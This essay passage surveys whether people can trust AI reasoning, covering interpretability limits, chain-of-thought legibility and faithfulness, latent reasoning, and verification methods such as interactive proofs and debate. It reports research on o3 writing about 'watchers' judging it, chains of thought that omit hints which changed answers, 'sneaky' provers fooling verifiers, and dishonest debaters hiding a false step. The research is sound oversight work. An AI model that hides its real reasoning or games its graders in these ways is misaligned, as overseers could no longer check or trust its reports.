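Reading an answer from an AI's calculations gets harder if the AI describes the world in different terms from ours. Philosophers call the kinds of things a theory includes its *ontology*. If nothing in the AI's calculations corresponds to "diamond", there may be no simple way to read off the answer, even for somebody who can see every number. A chemist asked whether a liquid is "pure" has a mild version of this problem, because the everyday word does not specify how many stray molecules are allowed. Wentworth's hypothesis suggests that such mismatches will be rare for ordinary objects, but it is less reassuring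 about new science, where people may not have formed the useful concepts yet.

Researchers have tested the first part of the problem more than the second. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt, and could still recover much of the correct information from the models' activations. But the questions were on topics such as addition, for which people already have all the concepts. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts came closer to testing a difference in ontology, and their progress suggests that people can partly learn a concept even when it has no translation.

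### What the unexplained part might contain

Current methods explain only a little of what a large model does. Lindsey and colleagues report that their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They also chose their published examples from the successes, and the model they studied is now two years old. The 2026 studies of convergence measure how similar models are to each other and don't explain how any one of them reaches an answer.

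Some of the gaps in these explanations come from the limits of the tools. The readable network that Lindsey and colleagues built does not replace the parts of the model that select which earlier words to use. In the question about opposites, one crucial step seems to happen in those parts, so their method cannot show it. A better tool might, and the step could turn out to be simple. The 113-hour clock would have looked like thousands of meaningless numbers to anyone who hadn't thought to look for waves. Other parts of a large model may be memorised facts, which can take up a lot of space but contain no reasoning to follow.

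The successes are not a fair sample either. Nanda and colleagues could recognise sines and cosines because mathematicians had already invented them. Researchers who label a feature by looking for what its examples have in common can only recognise a concept they already have or can form on the spot. A feature that stood for something truly unfamiliar would probably be left unlabelled, along with features that are merely messy.

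To tell these apart, researchers could show people many examples of an unlabelled feature, then ask them to predict which new texts will activate it. If people learn to do this, they have acquired at least part of the concept. If they fail, researchers could look for a short program that predicts the feature, as programmers could for the longest chess endings. If a short program predicts the feature well but people cannot learn it after long training with good examples, that would be much better evidence of a concept beyond us than a large unexplained remainder.

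## Can people read the reasoning that AI models write down?

Much of what happens inside a large neural network is still unexplained, but recent language models write out their working before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. If people can read it, they may be able to follow a model's reasoning without decoding its activations.

### Why the text is readable at first

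A language model writes in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. To choose one token, it sends the text so far through its layers once, in a *forward pass*. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes this as thinking "broadly but shallowly". In one pass, a model with 100 layers can do many steps in parallel but only about 100 in sequence. To do more in sequence, it has to write a token and read it back in the next pass, much as a person uses paper to multiply long numbers.

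In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that models built on the transformer, as nearly all leading ones are, must use the written chain of thought for any long enough series of steps. So for hard problems, the text contains information the model uses. People still might not understand it, because a model could give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think models don't do this by default, because they first learn by predicting an enormous amount of human writing. A model that has seen many worked solutions will tend to set out its own in the same way.

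### When only the answer counts

Developers then train the model further by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in its successful attempts. Suppose six of 16 attempts succeed, and the word "vantage" appears in five of those six but in only two of the ten failures. The model will probably use "vantage" more often next time, even if the word didn't help solve the problem. Because the program doesn't check the reasoning, training doesn't penalize the model for writing it in a way that no reader could understand.

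In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained in this way without first giving it readable examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's chains of thought mixed languages and were hard to read. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek started with readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward made performance slightly worse.

The effect can also be small. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers lowered the average legibility score by 2.1 points out of 100, compared with the original model. So a model's reasoning can stay about as readable as before, even when training doesn't reward readability. Korbak and colleagues worry that reasoning could become less readable as developers use more computing power for this kind of training.

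### Grading the text

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had one AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the chains of thought of five. It gave each chain a mark from 0 to 4 for *legibility*, which is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. It gave another for *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. The researchers used difficult questions in science and mathematics, along with visual puzzles, and graded only the chains that led to correct answers. As percentages of full marks, the averages were:

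| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No chain got less than 2 for legibility. Those that lost marks were mostly repetitive or convoluted, though DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese.

To check the grader, the researchers damaged some good chains, for example by putting them into code or replacing words with nonsense. Legibility scores then fell to between 0% and 50%. The grader can therefore recognise gibberish, but it may be a poor judge of what tires or confuses a person. The scores also don't measure whether a person could follow the whole argument, because a chain can get a perfect score if every passage is clear, even if it is far too long for anyone to keep in mind. Even small models can write chains of more than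 a thousand steps.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, in which a weaker model receives part of a reasoning chain and has to continue it. The test measures whether the weaker model can use the text, so nobody has to judge whether it looks clear. The same test would work with human readers. The paper also measures length, repetition and changes of direction, which make a text harder for people to read.

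The reasoning of newer models reads less like that of the five models Emmons and colleagues graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of OpenAI's previous models, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The institute could still generally understand the text, and expected that some of the obscure phrases would make sense in context. It tested only single exchanges, and had preliminary evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read later in a long task. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found similar signs in Codex 5.3, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. Non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the tokens in its reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

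Compressed reasoning may still be easy for the right reader. OpenAI's system card includes a question about unstable particles that travel close to the speed of light. A third of them reach a wall when their Lorentz factor, which measures how much their motion slows their decay, is about 20. What factor would get two thirds of them there? Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's working on the physics was one line:

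20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)

A physicist can fill in the steps the model left out. The fraction of particles that survive the trip is about e^(−k/γ), where γ is the Lorentz factor and k depends on the distance and the particle's lifetime. If one third survive at γ = 20, then k = 20 ln 3. For two thirds to survive, k/γ must equal ln(3/2), so γ = 20 ln 3 / ln(3/2), which is the number in the model's line. The question came with an odd instruction about capital letters, which may be why the model avoided words. A reader who had never met exponential decay would be lost, but mainly for lack of physics rather than because of the model's style.

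### Watchers, scoreboards and illusions

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, came to use strange vocabulary in its written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model wrote more about how somebody might grade or check its work. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but they became more common and more often referred to whoever or whatever might be judging the model from outside the task.

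The meaning of "Redwood" changed in a similar way. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety or testing. In five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

Other words, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", appear in passages that OpenAI calls degenerate. One extract reads, "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". Removing the words in brackets does not obviously change the meaning.

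Terms like "watchers" cause readers more trouble than the other group because they are easy to misread. Anyone can see that something is wrong with "makes illusions", but a sentence about watchers is good English, so a grader could give it full marks for legibility while misunderstanding it. OpenAI's researchers had to review a lot of text by hand to find these terms. Once they had collected enough examples from different stages of training, they could say roughly what the words meant, much as people learn a profession's jargon.

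That success suggests some of the vocabulary is useful shorthand. A single word for "whoever is marking this" saves space, and training didn't require a word that people would choose. Shorthand doesn't explain the degenerate passages well, because nobody has found a consistent meaning for "illusions". Those passages may be a side effect of training, like "vantage" in the invented example above, or noise that training never removed. In one informal test, a user scattered such words through a request and o3 ignored them, but it commented on other random words put in their place. This suggests the model treats them as filler, although it may handle a user's words differently from its own.

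A better experiment would be to delete or replace the odd words in a chain of thought and let the model continue. If it answered just as well, the words probably weren't helping it reach the answer. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, since the model might have done worse simply because the edited text was unlike anything it would write.

It is also unclear how typical o3 is. Models from several other companies have had a lot of reinforcement learning, yet their reasoning is much closer to ordinary English. Some researchers conclude that o3's vocabulary was an accident of how OpenAI trained it. Others suspect that those companies trained their models' reasoning to look normal. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing how each company trained its models.

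### Legible but not faithful

A chain of thought can be clear and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1. Researchers call a chain *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A person reading the other chains would have found a plausible argument that left out the hint.

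In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied single steps in a model's chain of reasoning. They stopped the model partway through a chain and had it finish the problem 50 times from that point. If 26 of the 50 attempts ended in the same answer as the original chain, that answer had a 52% chance at that point. They then did the same after the next step to measure how much that step had changed the odds.

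In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first changed nothing, while the second exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best model beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the highest score that the noise in the measurements allowed. A specially trained model identified the important steps fairly well in chains that ended in a wrong answer, but poorly in chains that ended in a right one. The chains came from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and people might read them differently from the AI judges.

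The measure also misses important steps. If a student always solves quadratic equations correctly and always writes down the formula first, her chance of success is 100% both before and after she writes it. The formula therefore scores zero, although she might fail without it. The same problem affects another of the paper's conclusions. When the smallest model wrote out long reasoning, 61% of its chains were more likely than not to end correctly at every point from the first step onwards, compared with 24% when it didn't. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began. But all 50 attempts included the rest of the reasoning, so a high chance of success at the start may show only that the model reasons reliably.

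Their results are better evidence that readers can't tell which steps made the difference than that the text is fake. Finished mathematical proofs have the same drawback, since they rarely show which line took a month to find.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model's words can carry far less information than the vectors it uses to choose them. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, each choice conveys at most about 17 bits. The vector behind that choice might contain 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits. In *latent reasoning*, the model passes such vectors to its next stage of thinking without first turning them into words. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues built a model that could take its last vector as its next input, in place of a token.

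A *looped transformer* does its extra thinking before it chooses each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues described one in 2025, which works like this:

1. Two layers turn the text so far into vectors.
2. A block of four layers combines these with another set of vectors, the *state*, which starts out as random numbers. The result is a new state.
3. The same block runs again on the new state and the original vectors. During training, it ran 32 times on average.
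4. Two final layers turn the last state into a prediction of the next token.

With 32 loops, the computation is 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers deep, although the model stores only eight layers. Its scores on reasoning tests improved as it looped more. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that this model, with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), performed like one with 50 billion. The original claim was only that the model kept improving until it used as much computation as a model of that size would.

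People can't read latent reasoning as text, because the states between loops are numbers. The model's developers can still inspect every number and look for features, as they do with any other network. But the tools they would use to interpret those states explain only a little of what ordinary models do.

Among leading models, GPT-6 Astra is the most widely suspected of reasoning like this. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report by the news site The Information, in which an anonymous source said that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra can't be looping dozens of times for each token, as Geiping's model does, and it still has to write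 down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

Astra can still do far more without writing than its predecessor. The AI Security Institute gave it competition mathematics problems without letting it write any working. Astra solved half of the problems that the institute rates at 30.9 minutes of difficulty, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate at 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Even if the true figure is lower, there are probably many problems for which readers would have found a page of working a year ago but might now find only an answer.

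### Should developers try to keep it readable?

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think people can read the reasoning that AI models write down. It has already helped people notice when a model was pursuing the wrong goal, when a test was faulty, and when a model had memorised the answers. They want developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when choosing a design or which version of a model to release. If the reasoning becomes less readable during training, for example, a company could go back to an earlier version. They accept that other considerations can sometimes outweigh readability, and that a chain of thought is always an incomplete record.

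Many people doubt that models' written reasoning will stay readable. Hashim explains that plain English is an inefficient way for a model to think, so competition may push companies towards designs that need less of it. The trend so far supports their doubts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute expected.

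*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) is more hopeful. It reports that training can make chains of thought more informative, even in models whose reasoning has become less so. It also treats missing information as a more pressing problem than illegible text. That seems right, because even if people learn to decode words like "watchers", they can't read a step that the model never wrote down.

Training a model to write readable reasoning could teach it to produce a pleasant account that has less to do with how it reaches its answers. Korbak and colleagues give this risk as a reason to be cautious about rewarding the text directly. The choice of reward may matter a lot. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, a model earned rewards when several other models could continue its unfinished reasoning to an answer, and its reasoning became both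 more faithful and easier to read. Any well-written story could satisfy a rule about clear English, but the other models could use the reasoning only if it contained the steps they needed.

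## Can people rely on reasoning they cannot follow?

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though hardly any have read the research. The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), argued that such beliefs can be rational. If he was right, people might also have good grounds to accept a machine's conclusion when they cannot follow its reasoning or have not been shown it.

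### Experts and their followers

Hardwig considered a layperson who has no evidence for a claim and may be unable to understand an expert's evidence for it. He argued that the layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has done the research and therefore has good reasons for the claim. Hardwig, who had struggled hopelessly with first-year calculus, believed the theory of relativity on these grounds. He pointed out that if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

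Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 paper by 99 physicists about short-lived "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. One group then spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. The work produced 47 examples of what the team was looking for. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the team as a whole knew the result.

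He also thought that laypeople should usually defer to experts instead of making up their own minds, and he later called this kind of trust blind. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), objected that laypeople can often find evidence about the experts themselves, such as who pays them. In one comparison Goldman cites, 38% of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Laypeople can also check some predictions. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will reach their town, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right.

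Agreement among experts counts for less if they have copied one another. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. If she accepts a claim, the odds that it is true quadruple. If a second, equally reliable expert accepts it independently, the odds quadruple again. But disciples who repeat whatever the first expert says add nothing, however many there are. This is why it mattered that different people had written the programs that checked the Riemann proof. If everyone had run the same program, a bug in it would have affected every check.

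Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, somebody had each piece of the evidence. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, it probably had many steps that nobody had read, so the chain ended with programs. To defend trust in the proof, we need to argue that people can rely on a process as well as on a person.

### Processes with a good record

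Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make such an argument for computer simulations, which are opaque in Humphreys' sense because nobody can go through all their steps. They start from Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

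Durán and Formanek add that scientists should have reasons to think a simulation is reliable. They name four sources: tests of the program against its equations and against the world, agreement between different models, the past record of the techniques, and expert knowledge. For example, researchers simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with two very different models, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though in one of them, 5% to 10% more of the population was infected.

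Durán and Formanek take this agreement as a good reason to believe the timing. It is some evidence, but the researchers had given both models the same starting conditions. If those were wrong, both models could have given the same wrong date, just as an expert and her disciple can share a mistake.

Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. A simulation may depend on a random number generator, which somebody has tested with another program, and so on. This is a problem for their theory, but it also arises when people trust their own eyesight.

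*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer a more serious objection from Humphreys, that a program can be right nearly every time and still make a rare mistake so bad that people should stop relying on it. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because a number for its horizontal velocity was too large for the format used by its guidance software, which could hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which flew differently and on which the software had always worked.

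Durán replies that after such a mistake, people should first run the program again under similar conditions to find out whether it was a fluke. If the mistake recurs, they should look for which reason for trusting the program was inadequate, incorrect or missing. That is sensible advice for investigators, but it would not have helped anyone deciding whether to launch, who had to notice beforehand that a good record on one rocket was poor evidence about another.

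The Ariane failure also illustrates the challenge, raised in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024), that a device's inner features may be essential to its reliability. Years of successful flights had not revealed the limit, but an engineer could have found it by examining the code.

A program can also be more reliable than a person overall but less reliable for the kind of case at hand. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that comparing a doctor with a program at different levels can give different results. Suppose that a program diagnoses 96% of adults correctly but only 60% of children, while a doctor diagnoses 90% of both correctly. If 950 of every 1,000 patients are adults, the program diagnoses 942 patients correctly and the doctor 900, but a parent should still prefer the doctor for their child.

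### Two balls and a coin

A track record is weak evidence when the next question is unlike the earlier ones. But sometimes a person can test an answer directly, even if they could never have worked it out themselves.

Ben cannot tell red from green. Ana says that two balls, which look the same to him, are different colours. He holds one in each hand, shows them to her, and puts them behind his back. Then he secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls really are different colours, Ana will always be right. If they are identical, she can only guess, and the chance that she guesses right every time is

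- 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds
- 1 in 1,048,576 after twenty rounds.

So Ben can become almost certain without trusting Ana or learning to see the difference. But he learns only that she can tell the balls apart. If one had a scratch that Ben hadn't noticed, she would pass the test even if both were red.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. A prover, who may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power, answers questions from a checker who can do only a moderate amount of computation. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the checker of a false one.

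The method also works for calculations. Let f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and suppose a prover claims that the values of f add up to 12 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The real total is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. The checker can catch the mistake without adding up the four values:

1. She asks for a formula that gives f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) for any x. The true formula is 5x + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To get 12, the prover has to give a false one, such as 6x + 3.
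2. She picks a random x, say 7. The false formula gives 45, so the prover has to defend 45 as the value of f(7, 0) + f(7, 1). She asks for a formula for f(7, y). The true one is 10y + 14, but the prover needs another false one, such as 17y + 14.
3. She picks a random y, say 4. The false formula gives 82. She works out f(7, 4) herself, gets 54, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so each false formula gives the right value for at most one number she might pick. With two variables she could easily add up the four values herself, but with 50 there would be more than a quadrillion values, and checking the total would take her only 50 rounds. If she picked each number from a million possibilities, she would accept a false total for a formula like this one with a chance of at most 1 in 20,000.

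In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this technique to prove a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. It means that a checker of this kind can get reliable answers to exactly those questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One such question is who will win a game on an enormous board if every move fills a square and both sides play perfectly. Working that out might take longer than the age of the universe, but a person with a computer could question a superhuman player and soon be almost certain which side wins, even if they had no idea why.

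The theorem does not guarantee that any real machine could act as the prover, which may require an impossible amount of computing. It also applies only to precisely stated questions.

### Debates between machines

Most arguments are in ordinary language, so nobody can check them by picking random numbers. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Suppose one system gives a false total for a thousand receipts. The other asks for the totals of the two halves, picks a half whose total is wrong, and asks the first system to divide that half again. After ten rounds, one receipt is left, and the judge can read it.

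In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew to be genuine, which is a great advantage. The judges also lacked only the text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning that would be too hard for them even if they had all the relevant information.

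Debate can fail if neither side can find the mistake. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent may know from a test like Miller's that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. An opponent who picks a range at random will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

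Beth Barnes described this problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. In this example the judge could run Miller's test herself, but many questions have no such test. She also can't reject every argument of this form, because an honest debater might use one about a number that really is prime.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One debater, the prover, still divides the question into parts. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the false part, only to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The prover then disputes one estimate, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator could give every range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. Those estimates add up to one expected factor, so the judge has no reason to believe the number is prime. The dishonest prover cannot show that any particular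 estimate is badly wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

An honest prover with a real prime would have much the same difficulty. Each estimate would be wrong by only one in a million, too little to establish in a debate. The method therefore needs arguments that remain convincing when the estimates for their parts are slightly wrong. A historian's case that rests on many separate documents may meet this requirement, but a long proof does not if a single false step would ruin it.

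### Writing for a weaker reader

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

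As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the prover had been writing for a small model. But the same training made them worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, since, unlike the verifier, they had not practised on its earlier tricks.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Researchers have since tried related methods, such as rewarding a model when other models can continue its reasoning.

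### Questions without an answer key

Many of the questions on which people would most like superhuman advice are less clear-cut than the cases discussed so far. Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answers to their problems, Ben knows whether he swapped the balls, and Hardwig limited his argument to claims for which there is evidence.

Suppose an AI system recommends a plan for reorganising a country's hospitals over twenty years. Officials can check its arithmetic and its sources, and after a year they can see whether its forecasts of waiting times were right. They cannot check its forecasts for the twentieth year in advance, and even when that year comes, they will see only what happened under the plan, not what would have happened without it. Goldman's method of checking predictions works well for eclipses because anyone can eventually see the answer. For the hospital plan, a good record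 on one-year forecasts is some evidence about the later years, but as Ariane 5 showed, something that worked under earlier conditions can fail under new ones.

Officials also have to decide whether shorter waits in cities are worth longer journeys for people in villages. They could learn from more data how long the journeys would be, but not how much that should matter. To judge the Riemann proof, a person had to read about twenty lines stating what it proved. Nobody can define a good health service in twenty lines, and people would disagree about any attempt.

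A debate could still help, because an opponent might point out that the plan had ignored the villages. But the judge's opinion would be the only measure of success, so training would reward a persuasive bad argument as much as a good one. If officials cannot follow the reasons for such a plan, it seems wise to try it first in one region, where they can compare the results with those in other regions and change the plan.

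### Twenty minutes on video

Theoretical computer scientists can usually state their questions exactly, but they still want someone to understand the answers. STOC, one of their leading conferences, has changed its rules for 2027 because AI makes it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes three worries: too many papers, more mediocre ones, and speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own work. STOC received 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences and the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had expected.

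Each author may now be listed on at most five papers, and the submissions are public. Authors and reviewers may both use language models. Every paper must also include a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

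Other conferences have focused on the number of papers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has limited each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field.

STOC's video tests whether an author understands a proof, which might still be wrong. Lean, a proof checker, can establish that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. A good talk is fairly weak evidence of understanding, because an author could learn a script written by a language model. Reviewers would learn more by changing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking which step of the proof fails, but they can't do that with a recording. Authors whose papers are accepted will have to present them in Atlanta in June 2027, where the audience can ask such questions.
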